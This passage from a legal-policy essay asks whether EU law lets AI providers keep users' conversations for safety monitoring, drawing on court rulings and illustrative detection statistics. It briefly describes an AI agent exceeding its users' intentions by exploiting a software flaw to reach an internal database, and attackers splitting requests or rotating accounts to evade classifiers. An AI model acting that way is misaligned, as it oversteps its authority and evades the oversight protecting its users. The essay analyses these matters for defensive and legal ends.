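| Protecting stolen accounts | Usually little | A sudden change in how someone uses the account |
| Controlling AI agents | A plainly unauthorised action | A series of small steps beyond the task |
| Enforcing terms | An openly prohibited request | Many linked accounts, or copying in bulk |

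One exchange is nearly always enough to identify an abusive image. For self-harm, the current exchange matters most, because a person in danger needs a response within minutes, and keeping a copy for 30 days afterwards does not speed up that response. A record of past weeks might reveal a slow decline, but a provider would have to show that it looks for such a pattern and can do something useful when it finds one.

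AI agents fall in between. A single task can run to hundreds of steps, so its record alone may contain the whole problem. In November 2026 Anthropic launched a public beta of its previously announced system for businesses, which searches for patterns across requests in storage that the customer controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the system can help identify agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The customer has a more obvious interest in such monitoring than a user whom the provider suspects of hacking does.

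Conversation history can also help an innocent user. If the woman in Vienna had asked Claude a month earlier how to set up her new router, her later question about the lost password would look much less suspicious. This is a reason to let a reviewer see some context, though she might still prefer that nobody kept either conversation.

### How often a flag is right

Serious misuse is rare, which makes it difficult to detect reliably. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it flags about 10,000 harmless conversations along with 95 harmful ones.

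- Harmful conversations flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Harmless conversations flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one in a hundred of the detector's flags are correct, even though the detector seems excellent. Catching every harmful conversation would add only five correct flags. For half its flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless conversations.

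The provider could raise the share of correct flags by counting more things as harmful. If 10,000 of the conversations broke some rule, nearly half of the flags would be correct. But most of those would concern minor breaches, which justify much less intrusion.

Combining signals over time works better. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, all 100 harmful ones come from ten of those accounts, and the provider investigates an account only after three flags. There are 120 ways to choose three conversations out of ten, so if false alarms occur at random, a harmless account has a chance of about 120 × 0.001³, or one in 8 million, of reaching three flags. Probably no innocent account would reach the threshold, while practically all ten harmful ones would.

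In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, because security testers and toxicologists ask suspicious-looking questions every day. If 1,000 of the accounts belong to such people, and the detector flags a tenth of their conversations, about 70 will reach three flags. The provider would then investigate roughly 80 accounts and be right in ten cases. One in eight is a large improvement on one in a hundred, but most of the people investigated would still be innocent, and most of those would have a good professional reason for their questions.

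The three-flag rule also does badly against the tactics in Anthropic's cases. If attackers divide their work so well that the detector flags only one in five of their harmful conversations, the rule catches about a third of their accounts. Someone who uses a new account for every conversation escapes it, unless the provider links the accounts by other means, such as payment details or repeated wording. Linking accounts this way requires the provider to collect and compare more data about everyone.

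Published figures from AI providers don't establish how well their systems work in practice. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and investigations. Because this figure counts only successes, calculating an error rate would also require the number of flags that reviewers rejected, and judging how much the system misses would require an estimate of the misuse nobody found.

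Two details in the September report give at least a hint. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had chosen the group as suspicious. The company also linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

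### Air passengers and wrong matches

The Court of Justice dealt with a high error rate in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive requires airlines to give national authorities the booking data of passengers on flights into and out of the EU. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria that officials set in advance. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

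In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the software had identified were wrong matches. The Court of Justice of the European Union acknowledged that this fairly substantial number could limit the system's suitability. It still found the system suitable because the automated checks had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. But given the errors, the court said, suitability depended essentially on staff properly checking each match before passing it on to other authorities.

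The digital rights network EDRi regretted the outcome, arguing in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the court should not have upheld the directive. But the judges upheld it only by reading it much more narrowly than its text required, and several of the limits they set are relevant to AI providers.

The judges held that the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change those criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. They worried that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had produced a match, which would make human review pointless and leave the person flagged unable to challenge the result in court. The criteria also had to take account of circumstances in a person's favour, and officials had to review them regularly to reduce false matches.

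An AI provider's classifier is usually built with machine learning, but that alone would not bring it under this ban. If staff train and test it, then leave it unchanged until the next version, it does not rewrite its own criteria. The worry about explanations still applies, because a reviewer who sees only a high safety score has to judge the conversation afresh. The ban comes from the wording of one directive, so a court that relied on it here would be borrowing the reasoning rather than applying a general rule about AI.

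The Court of Justice also limited storage. The Belgian law kept everyone's booking data for five years. The Court accepted this for all passengers for the first six months, because the authorities needed time to search for people whom nobody had suspected. After that, they could keep data for the full five years only on passengers for whom objective material, such as a "verified positive match", suggested a risk of terrorism or serious crime connected, at least indirectly, with air travel.

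Anthropic's policy has a similar structure, with a shorter period for most data and a longer one for flagged conversations, but it lacks the word "verified". Its two-year period for consumers starts with an automated flag, and the company does not say whether a human has to confirm it. If roughly five in six flags were wrong, most of the conversations kept for two years would belong to people who had done nothing to justify the longer period.

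The six-month period is not a safe benchmark for conversations either, because chat histories lack two limits that the judges stressed. Booking data covers only certain aspects of a person's life, and the directive forbids processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

In *Ligue des droits humains*, the judges also ruled that authorities may not keep the data in a single database that they can consult for other purposes, because the directive lists its purposes exhaustively. The GDPR does not impose such a strict separation on companies, but a single copy that serves several purposes would be harder to defend.

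### How much proof the courts demand

Courts ask for little proof that a surveillance measure works. In *Digital Rights Ireland* the court found it enough that the records gave investigators additional opportunities, and in *Ligue des droits humains* it accepted a few real successes even though a large majority of matches were wrong. The judges did not set a minimum success rate in either case or compare the number of offenders found with the number of people monitored.

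By that standard, Anthropic's cases are probably enough for cyberattacks, fraud and weapons, provided people check the flags. The September report is at least as concrete as the evidence that satisfied the judges in the passenger case. A court might discount the report because the company wrote it, but the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, so most of the evidence will come from the company anyway.

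The evidence for retention must relate to the specific aim it is meant to serve. In *Meta*, the judges did not treat the general importance of network security as proof that a particular set of data was needed for it. By the same reasoning, a provider cannot use a case of Russian espionage to justify keeping conversations about self-harm. It would need some evidence that keeping old conversations leads to earlier or better help, and Anthropic's threat reports cover other subjects.

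A low success rate that passes the suitability test can still count against a provider when a court balances the interests. If 99 out of 100 flags are wrong, the storage harms many innocent people for each offender it helps to catch, and the court has to weigh that harm. Providers would therefore do well to publish how many of their flags are right.

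## Whether everyone's conversations must be kept

A provider may prove that stored conversations help it catch misuse but fail to show that it must store everyone's. Storing everyone's conversations is necessary only if no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as effectively. The Court of Justice has applied this test in most detail to the records that telephone and internet companies keep about their customers, and it has mostly ruled against storing everyone's.

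### From Tele2 to La Quadrature du Net

The day after *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Swedish telephone company Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop keeping the records. Swedish law still required it to keep them, and the regulator ordered it to continue. In Britain, the politician Tom Watson and others challenged a similar law. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed both disputes in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016).

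The 2006 directive no longer existed, so the judges tested the national laws against the ePrivacy Directive, read in the light of the Charter. That directive lets companies keep traffic data (the metadata of a communication) for a few purposes, such as billing, after which they must erase it or make it anonymous. States may make exceptions to fight crime, but courts must interpret these strictly. The Swedish law made the exception the rule by covering every subscriber, as the 2006 directive had, and the judges held that EU law does not allow this. They also considered freedom of expression, under Article 11 of the Charter, because people who know that their data is kept may communicate less.

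For laws aimed at crime, this settled the point that *Digital Rights Ireland* had left open. Several governments then argued that EU law did not cover retention for national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *La Quadrature du Net*, a ruling on cases from France and Belgium. As Mitsilegas and colleagues explain, EU law applies because a private company processes the data, whatever the source of its obligation. A state that intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies, must instead comply with its own constitution and the Convention.

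According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), the judgment confirmed the ban on general retention but allowed an exception for states that face a serious threat to national security. Under the resulting scale, a more important aim permits a more intrusive kind of retention. The Court designed this scale for states and has never placed an AI provider's aims on it, so the last column of the table is an estimate.

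| Aim | What a state may require of companies | Nearest safety aims of an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present, or foreseeable | General retention of traffic and location data for a limited, renewable period, under an order that a court or independent body can review | Stopping a specific biological plot or a state-backed attack on vital systems |
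| Fighting serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security | Targeted retention; quick preservation of data that companies already hold; general retention of IP addresses | Stopping weapons development, major cyberattacks, organised fraud, child sexual abuse and threats to life |
| Fighting crime in general | General retention of users' civil identity, such as the name behind a SIM card | Stopping petty fraud and most account theft |
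| Any other aim | Nothing under these rules | Preventing self-harm, controlling AI agents where no crime is involved, enforcing terms |

No row of the table permits the general storage of content. A company also cannot use the first row, because only a state can issue the order. Preventing self-harm may be the most urgent aim on the list, but it does not fit well in any row. The Court of Justice accepts that states have duties to protect children and other vulnerable people, but it has held that those duties cannot justify such a serious intrusion on people whose data has no link to that aim.

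In April 2024 the Court of Justice relaxed the rule in the third row, in a case about a French scheme against illegal file-sharing. It allowed general retention of IP addresses even for ordinary offences, if companies keep them so strictly separate from other data that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. The way a company stores data can therefore make an intrusion less serious, which strengthens the legal case for the newer monitoring systems described below.

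### SpaceNet and the short retention periods

Germany's retention law was much milder than those the Court of Justice had already rejected. Companies had to keep most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The law barred them from keeping the content of communications, the websites people visited or data from email services. They had to encrypt the records, store them apart from their ordinary systems, log every access and involve at least two authorised people in each one. According to eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law*, the scheme had been on hold since 2017. The German court that referred the case thought the shorter periods and smaller range of data might justify a different ruling.

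In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Germany's data retention law covered practically the whole population despite its exemptions. The law exempted certain helplines and similar bodies, but only about 1,300 were on the list, and it still covered the data of lawyers, doctors and journalists.

The judges held that storage is serious "regardless of the length of the retention period" if the data allows precise conclusions about someone's private life. Four weeks of locations and ten weeks of contacts were enough to build a profile. The law's strict rules on access did not justify requiring companies to keep the data, because storage and access are separate interferences and each needs its own justification.

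The judges rejected the European Commission's argument that particularly serious crime should be treated like a threat to national security. They reasoned that a threat to national security has to rest on concrete circumstances, while crime is a general and permanent risk. By that reasoning, the worry that somebody might use a model to design a pathogen belongs in the second row of the table, however terrible the result would be. Evidence that a particular group was doing so could move it to the first row.

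Several governments also objected that only general retention works. The judges replied that investigators use many methods, and that states can combine targeted retention, quick preservation and stored IP addresses. A state that finds it hard to define whom to target is still not entitled to store everyone's data. The judges did not find that these alternatives would catch as many offenders. Strict necessity therefore seems to tolerate some loss of effectiveness in practice, although its textbook definition does not.

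The judges made an exception for IP addresses, allowing their general retention partly because an address may be the only means of identifying someone who committed an offence online. An AI provider can argue that stored history is likewise the only means of detecting an attack split into harmless-looking requests.

### A 30-day log of conversations

Anthropic's 30-day retention period for its most capable models is slightly longer than the German limit for location data and less than half the limit for other records. After *SpaceNet*, a provider can't expect such a short period to justify keeping everyone's conversations.

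It also stores content, which the German law excluded. The judges have said that a profile built from metadata is no less sensitive than content, but that was a reason to protect metadata more and doesn't support protecting content less. A month of chats may reveal less about someone's movements and contacts than her telephone records would, but it is likely to reveal more about her health, money and worries, often in her own words.

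The analogy weakens because the German companies stored data for the authorities under a legal obligation, while an AI provider stores conversations by choice and for its own purposes. Without that obligation, the companies would have had to erase much of the data. The ePrivacy Directive also probably does not cover a one-to-one chatbot, in which case the argument that an exception must not become the rule has no legal basis here. The GDPR requires each use of personal data to be necessary for its purpose, but it does not generally ban storage. The Court of Justice has also accepted storing all air passengers' data for six months, so EU law allows general retention in some cases.

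The requirement of a link between the data and the aim carries over more easily to companies that retain conversations by choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied it in *Digital Rights Ireland* under the Charter alone, and courts interpret the GDPR in light of the Charter. Acting by choice also does not obviously help a company legally. In *Tele2*, the Court noted that the confidentiality of communications binds private bodies as well as states. A telephone company that recorded everyone's calls for the police on its own initiative would be in a worse legal position than one acting under orders. Fraud detection is a fairer comparison for safety monitoring, and the ePrivacy Directive lets a company's staff handle traffic data for that purpose as far as necessary.

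A court would therefore probably use *SpaceNet* to demand a separate justification for each safety aim, and would be less likely to treat it as an automatic ban.

### Storing only some accounts

Targeted retention can cover people who are not suspects. In *SpaceNet*, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed states to select people by objective evidence, such as an earlier conviction for a serious crime with a high risk of reoffending. States may also store the data of everyone in places that have a high crime rate or are particularly vulnerable, including airports and railway stations. They may use other objective and non-discriminatory criteria, as long as these don't reintroduce general retention.

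An AI provider could store conversations from accounts that have a confirmed violation or share payment details with a banned account. It could also select by subject, such as virology, but would then mostly collect the work of legitimate researchers. Anthropic might argue that its 30-day rule is already targeted because it applies only to its most capable models, much as retention can be targeted at a place such as an airport. This argument is decent for Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, but much weaker for the Fable models, which ordinary subscribers can use for any purpose.

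Quick preservation also has a simple equivalent, in which the provider freezes whatever an account contains when a classifier flags a conversation and starts storing what follows. The earlier invented example of a million accounts with ten conversations each, including ten attackers' accounts, gives a rough idea of how much this would miss. Suppose again that the classifier flags one in five of the attackers' conversations and one in a thousand harmless ones, and that storage begins with the first flag.

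- Attackers' accounts with at least one flag: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%
- Average position of the first flag in those accounts: about the fourth conversation
- Innocent accounts with at least one flag: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%, or about 10,000

If an attacker was flagged, the log would contain roughly seven of the ten conversations in their account. It would contain nothing from 99% of innocent users. General retention would also keep the attacker's other three conversations, but it would require storing ten million conversations.

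The example favors the milder method by assuming that attackers keep their accounts. Someone who opens a new account for every conversation would leave only scattered fragments. With a full log, investigators who find one such account can search past conversations from other accounts for the same wording. This is probably the best reason for storing everything, and a provider could support it with figures on how often such searches found accounts that no classifier had flagged.

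### The dispute over detection orders

Lawyers for two EU institutions have argued over whether a measure that covers every user of one service is general or targeted. In May 2022 the Commission proposed letting national courts or independent authorities order a messaging service to use software that searches for known images of child sexual abuse, new images and attempts to groom children. An order could last up to 24 months, or 12 for grooming.

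The lawyers of the Council of the European Union had warned that such orders might compromise the essence of the right to privacy. They also regarded the orders as general and expected them to fail the proportionality test. They thought offenders would move elsewhere, so the authorities might have to extend the orders until they covered nearly all private messages. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice had allowed automated screening of everyone's metadata only against a threat to national security, so the lawyers thought it unlikely to accept screening of content to fight crime. They also complained that the proposal set no acceptable error rate. They advised limiting orders to people whom the authorities had reasonable grounds to connect with abuse, at least indirectly.

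European Commission staff answered three weeks later in *Balancing the rights of children with users’ rights* (2023), a working paper that does not state the Commission's official position. They considered the orders targeted because each would apply to one service, for a limited time and for specific material, and only after milder precautions had failed. They argued that if the Court of Justice lets a state store the data of everyone in an airport, it can accept a measure that covers everyone in a digital space.

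They argued mainly that detection differs from retention. A scan that reports only "hit" or "no hit" does not create the large pools of stored data that had worried the judges, from which someone could later reconstruct private lives. They added that in these cases "the content is the crime", so nobody can find the images without examining messages. They admitted that the Court of Justice had never ruled on such a measure and that the answer was uncertain.

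The distinction between detection and retention is sound, I think any court would have to take it seriously.

The airport comparison is less convincing because a traveller spends a few hours in an airport, whereas a messaging service may carry most of someone's private correspondence for years. "Hit or no hit" also makes scanning sound more mechanical than it is. Software can compare a known image with a list, but it can only estimate whether a new image is abusive or a conversation involves grooming, and every wrong hit may expose an innocent message to a reviewer.

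The Council dropped mandatory detection from its negotiating position in November 2025, so the Court of Justice has not had to decide who was right. An AI provider can quote the Commission's paper to argue for scanning every prompt, but doing so weakens its case for keeping them. The phrase about content being the crime applies to a request for an abusive image, but not to an attack assembled from requests that each look like ordinary web development.

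### Five designs

The necessity test needs real alternatives to compare. AI providers have at least five, and they can combine them.

| Design | What remains stored | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and discard | No text; perhaps a score | Misuse visible in a single exchange | Cannot connect harmless-looking requests |
| Keep only flagged conversations | A small share of the text | Repeated flags, with evidence for a reviewer | Misses the pieces that raise no flag |
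| Keep everything for 30 days at the provider | All text | Patterns across requests and accounts, including by backward search | Exposes everyone's text to leaks, misuse and official demands |
| Keep everything in storage the customer controls | All text, outside the provider's hands | Patterns across one customer's requests | The customer may be the culprit |
| Keep only aggregate statistics | Summaries of large groups of conversations | New kinds of misuse and unusual trends | Does not identify who is responsible |

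Scanning conversations and then discarding them can do more than the table suggests if the provider keeps the scores. To investigate accounts after three flags, for example, a provider needs to store only a count for each account and none of the text, although a count alone is hard to challenge.

The best-known tool for aggregate statistics is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, drops groups that come from too few accounts and gives each remaining group a description. Analysts can browse the groups without opening a conversation. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the company's rules.

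Clio is a less intrusive way to examine conversations, but the provider must still store them at least until the next analysis, because the software has to process the text before it can summarise it. In its safety work, Anthropic also let a small number of authorised staff trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved, so the results were more than statistics. Aggregates seem most useful for deciding what a classifier should detect next.

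### How the two new systems work

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer, or are preparing, a version of customer-controlled storage. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, explained why with an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A filter that checks one request at a time may allow both.

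Under Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on 19 August 2026, the existing filters still check each request. The prompts and answers are then stored on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated systems analyse related conversations together. If they detect a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity and decides whether to act. OpenAI's staff do not see the text unless the customer chooses to share it for an appeal. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse remain an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

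Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, works in much the same way. Each customer keeps its data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain a copy after the transfer. Automated monitoring searches the stored conversations and opens a "Safety Case" when it detects a possible threat. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's security team must look up the conversations in its own records. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, and the company does not train models or classifiers on them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data within its own systems.

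The two systems were at different stages when their makers last described them. OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August and planned to start rolling it out and publish a technical paper in September. Anthropic announced its system on 1 September and opened a public beta for eligible organisations in November, but support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic does not charge for the safeguards, but customers pay for the storage.

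Axios quotes a risk report from August in which Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" and expected it to be unpopular. A few weeks later, the company offered businesses an alternative in which the data is still retained, but Anthropic does not hold it and its staff do not read it.

### Whether a bare alert is personal data

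If OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, it may argue that it holds no personal data about the person the alert concerns. The closest judgment is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Several shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

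The Court of Justice held that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it. The coded comments were personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte had reasonable means of identifying the people who wrote them. But the SRB's duty to inform those people depended on what the SRB itself could know when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify any of them.

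An alert is personal data for the business customer, because the customer's security team can match it with an employee's conversation. Whether it is personal data for OpenAI depends on the customer. A warning about malware somewhere in a bank with 40,000 employees probably identifies no one, but the same warning about a self-employed programmer identifies that programmer. An alert with a code for an individual user would also be personal data for OpenAI if OpenAI could require the customer to reveal the user's name. In *Breyer*, the Court of Justice treated an IP address as personal data for a website operator that had legal means of finding out whose it was.

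Even if the argument succeeded, it would help OpenAI little. The software still reads personal data to produce the alert, and the GDPR applies to that reading. *EDPS v SRB* also suggests that a business should tell its staff about the alerts before they start typing, whether or not OpenAI can identify the staff. The argument hardly applies to consumer accounts, since the provider knows whose account it has flagged.

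### Whether a milder means exists

Two leading providers have designed monitoring that works across many requests without letting their own staff read the text. Any provider that stores readable conversations and calls this necessary would therefore have to explain why a method it considers good enough for a bank does not work for other users.

A provider can point out that the new systems limit who can read conversations but still store all of them, so they don't show that anyone can detect divided attacks without general retention. Under *SpaceNet*, tighter control over access does not remedy the interference caused by the storage itself, though the 2024 ruling on IP addresses suggests that strict separation of the stored data can make it less serious.

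Customer-held logs may even be worse for some people. The alerts go to the customer, and as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer has to provide the staff to review them. An employee who asks her company's assistant about depression might prefer a log at Anthropic, where nobody knows her, to one that her employer controls. The employer would also have to satisfy the *Bărbulescu* criteria on notice and monitoring.

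It is also unclear whether the systems work as well as a log kept by the provider. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Pogorelec's report on Anthropic's beta gives a detection rate. Anthropic found the Yemeni missile group and its other published cases with its older methods. Keeping records in separate stores probably makes it harder to connect several customers, and a customer who is himself the attacker has little reason to investigate his own alerts. The provider can still suspend him based on the signal, but without the text it may find it hard to distinguish him from a security tester. A court that required the less intrusive alternative to be equally effective could not yet find that it is, though a court that followed *SpaceNet* might not require equal effectiveness.

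Consumers are the hardest case. They have no storage account for this purpose and no security team, and a person planning an attack could delete the evidence. Axios reports that OpenAI's system does not cover its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic's consumer plans have not gained the new protections either.

Encrypted storage at the provider does not require customers to have their own storage. A consumer version could encrypt conversations with keys that the provider's staff do not have, and release the text to a small independent team only after an automated alert. Somebody would have to pay for that team and decide who appoints it. A court could take these difficulties into account, but they do not make the idea impossible.

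The chats that the woman in Vienna wants Claude to keep need no such arrangement. Necessity is much harder to show when only the safety team wants the text, as with an unflagged conversation in a temporary chat. A provider could scan such a conversation at once for abusive images, explicit threats or signs of immediate self-harm, then discard it. It has a better case for briefly keeping every conversation to detect cyberattacks and weapons work spread over many sessions, but that case depends largely on detection figures that only providers can supply.

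## How long conversations may be kept

European courts ask separately whether a company may store data and how long it may keep it, and each further period needs its own justification, because the reason for storing a conversation may weaken over time. An investigator may need yesterday's prompts to connect two parts of an attack. Two years later, the attack has usually succeeded or failed, but the text still reveals just as much about the writer's health or debts.

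The GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), lets a company keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. This principle was one of the rules at issue in the Court of Justice's *Digi* (2022). Archives, researchers and statisticians may keep data for longer, with safeguards. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so each company has to choose one and be able to defend it.

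Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault in 2018. It did not delete the copy when testing ended, and an ethical hacker accessed it in 2019. The judges accepted that testing and correcting errors fitted the purpose for which Digi had collected the data, since it needed working records to serve its subscribers, but they did not accept that it could keep the copy afterwards. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that processing that begins lawfully can become unlawful once the company no longer needs the data. Failing to delete the copy therefore broke the rule, whether or not Digi misused it.

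### SCHUFA's three years

The leading case on how long a private company may keep personal data is the Court of Justice's *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. When a German court frees an insolvent person from their remaining debts, a public register shows this for six months. SCHUFA copied such entries and kept them for three years, following a code of conduct that the credit agencies' association had written and the data protection authority had approved. Two people who had been through insolvency asked the authority in Hesse to order deletion, and it refused.

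The judges accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing who is likely to repay, and noted that EU law obliges them to check. But they considered the interference serious, because lenders count the information against the person. They added that the longer an agency stores the information, the greater the effect on private life and the stricter the requirements for keeping it. They also found that the necessity and balancing tests merge when a court assesses a storage period. Whether a shorter period would be enough depends on how the benefit of the extra months compares with the harm they cause.

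The deciding factor was that the German legislature had limited the register to six months, after which it considered that the person's interests outweigh the public's interest in the information. Clearing the debts was meant to let people return to economic life, and SCHUFA's longer storage would undermine that. After six months, SCHUFA could therefore no longer rely on legitimate interests and had to erase the data as soon as possible. The industry's code of conduct did not justify longer storage, because such a code cannot change the conditions in the GDPR.

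The first six months were less clear. SCHUFA argued that it could not answer lenders quickly if it had to wait for a request before collecting data. The judges left the German court to decide whether a second copy was strictly necessary while the register was open and no lender had yet asked for the data. Even if the copy was necessary, a person could object, and SCHUFA would then have to delete the data unless it proved overriding grounds for keeping it.

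No legislature has chosen a period for AI conversations, so a court would lack the benchmark that decided *SCHUFA*. It could still apply that judgment's reasoning about industry practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all keep some of their business logs for 30 days, but this shared practice is weaker evidence than SCHUFA's code, which a regulator had approved. SCHUFA also had to delete accurate information about insolvencies to let people start again, so an AI company will struggle to defend keeping an unverified suspicion for longer.

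### Storage without a limit

Maximillian Schrems, whose complaint about data transfers to the United States had led to the 2015 judgment, later sued Meta in Austria. He complained that it used information about his sexual orientation to choose his advertisements. According to Out-Law's *EU court ruling considers how GDPR applies to social media*, he had not mentioned his orientation on Facebook but had spoken about it at a public panel discussion. Meta tracked its users on other companies' websites through cookies and similar tools.

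In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a social network may not use all the data it obtains about people to target advertisements without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. The Court based this on data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the data its purpose requires. Out-Law also quotes the judges as calling unlimited storage for advertising disproportionate "in any event". Meta therefore could not justify such storage by showing that old data made its advertisements more effective.

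A court would not automatically extend that absolute rule to safety, because preventing a cyberattack matters more than targeting advertisements. However, Anthropic's exception for storage "necessary to combat violations" and OpenAI's rule on banned accounts have almost no limit. Both companies could reply that "necessary" is itself a limit, and that the GDPR lets a company publish the criteria for deciding a retention period when it cannot state the period itself. That reply is fair if somebody regularly checks whether the storage is still necessary.

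The judges' objection to treating all types of data alike is also relevant to Anthropic's two-year maximum, which is the same for any flagged violation of its usage policy, whether the flag is for spam or nerve agents.

### John Catt's police file

The European Court of Human Rights' *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) is the clearest example of why regular checks matter. John Catt, born in 1925, had been active in the peace movement since 1948. From 2005 he joined protests against a weapons manufacturer in Brighton, some of which turned violent. Police arrested him twice for obstructing the highway, but no court convicted him. When he asked for his data in 2010, he received 66 entries from what the police called the Extremism database. Thirteen concerned events other than the protests against the manufacturer, including a trade union conference. The entries usually gave his name, date of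 birth and address, and sometimes described his appearance.

The police refused to delete the entries and gave no reasons. Britain's Supreme Court sided with the police by four votes to one, partly because Catt had protested in public and the entries contained nothing intimate. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation. They accepted that the police had good reason to collect the data, since officers often cannot judge the value of information until later, and that the police may have needed to keep it for a time. But they found no pressing need to keep it for as long as the police had.

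No rule set a maximum period. The police had to keep the entries for at least six years and then review them, but the judges saw no sign that any review had been meaningful. During the case, the government had to admit that the database contained six records mentioning Catt, although the British courts had known of only two. Officers had concluded that he was not a danger to anyone. The data revealed his political opinions, so they needed stronger protection.

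The government argued that deletion would be too burdensome because the database was only partly automated. The judges answered that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty to justify keeping the data. The Court of Justice (2024) has since required periodic reviews even when police keep the fingerprints and DNA of convicted people.

Anthropic's published maximums of two and seven years improve on the British system. But the exception for combating violations can extend the two-year limit, and the company does not promise any review during retention. An AI provider would also find the argument about burden harder to make than the police did, because its records are digital and its own software can search them.

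### Thirty days for everything

The phrase "30 days" refers to two different rules. Anthropic's rule for business customers and OpenAI's rule for temporary chats ordinarily limit storage to 30 days. For consumer chats, Anthropic starts the 30 days when the user deletes the conversation, so if the woman in Vienna never deletes her question about the router, the period never begins.

Providers that normally keep conversations for up to 30 days base that limit on the time they need to link related requests. The limit stays the same when a safety check finds nothing. A provider could delete conversations with very low risk scores after a week, but the parts of an attack split across several requests may also score low.

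The right to object is of little use when a provider keeps conversations only briefly. A company normally has one month to respond to an objection, and it may have deleted the conversation by then. In practice, the provider therefore has to justify the retention period in advance for all users.

It could do so by checking how many past cases of divided misuse its systems would have found with a shorter log. The following invented figures are for a provider that receives 10 million conversations a day and has 200 confirmed cases to test.

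| Length of log | Cases found | Conversations in the log at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 150 | 70 million |
| 14 days | 180 | 140 million |
| 30 days | 190 | 300 million |

Extending retention from 14 to 30 days would find ten more cases and add another 160 million conversations to the log. A court might well accept the longer period if the ten cases were attempts to build biological weapons, but probably not if they were spam. Providers can run this test on data they already hold, so the absence of published results counts somewhat against them.

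If the results are good, 30 days is the easiest of the three periods to defend on length alone. *SpaceNet* is still an obstacle, because the Court of Justice did not accept that a short retention period justifies storing everyone's data.

### Two years for a flagged conversation

Anthropic ties the two-year period to an automated flag. If a reviewer decides that the flag was wrong, there is no longer a violation to combat, and by the reasoning in *Digi* the extra storage should end. Anthropic could answer that it needs mistaken flags to improve its classifier, which is a sensible use and resembles the error correction that the judges accepted in *Digi*. But this would justify keeping the text only until the engineers have finished that work, and a sample without names would often be enough.

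Many flagged conversations may never reach a reviewer, in which case they lack the verified match that the judges mentioned in *Ligue des droits humains*. A provider without the staff to check its flags within a few weeks has a poor argument for keeping the conversations for two years.

A user who suspects that her conversations have been flagged can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 of the GDPR, but the provider may refuse to disclose the flag, arguing that this would help people evade detection. The British police made a similar argument to Catt, writing that an intelligence database "loses all efficacy" unless it stays confidential. The Strasbourg judges counted the unexplained refusals against the government. A provider could usually confirm that a flag exists, and let the user object to it, without revealing how the classifier works.

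Anthropic keeps the data associated with feedback, including a thumbs-down, for five years. A user who gives a thumbs-down to protest a mistaken refusal could therefore cause her conversation to be stored for longer.

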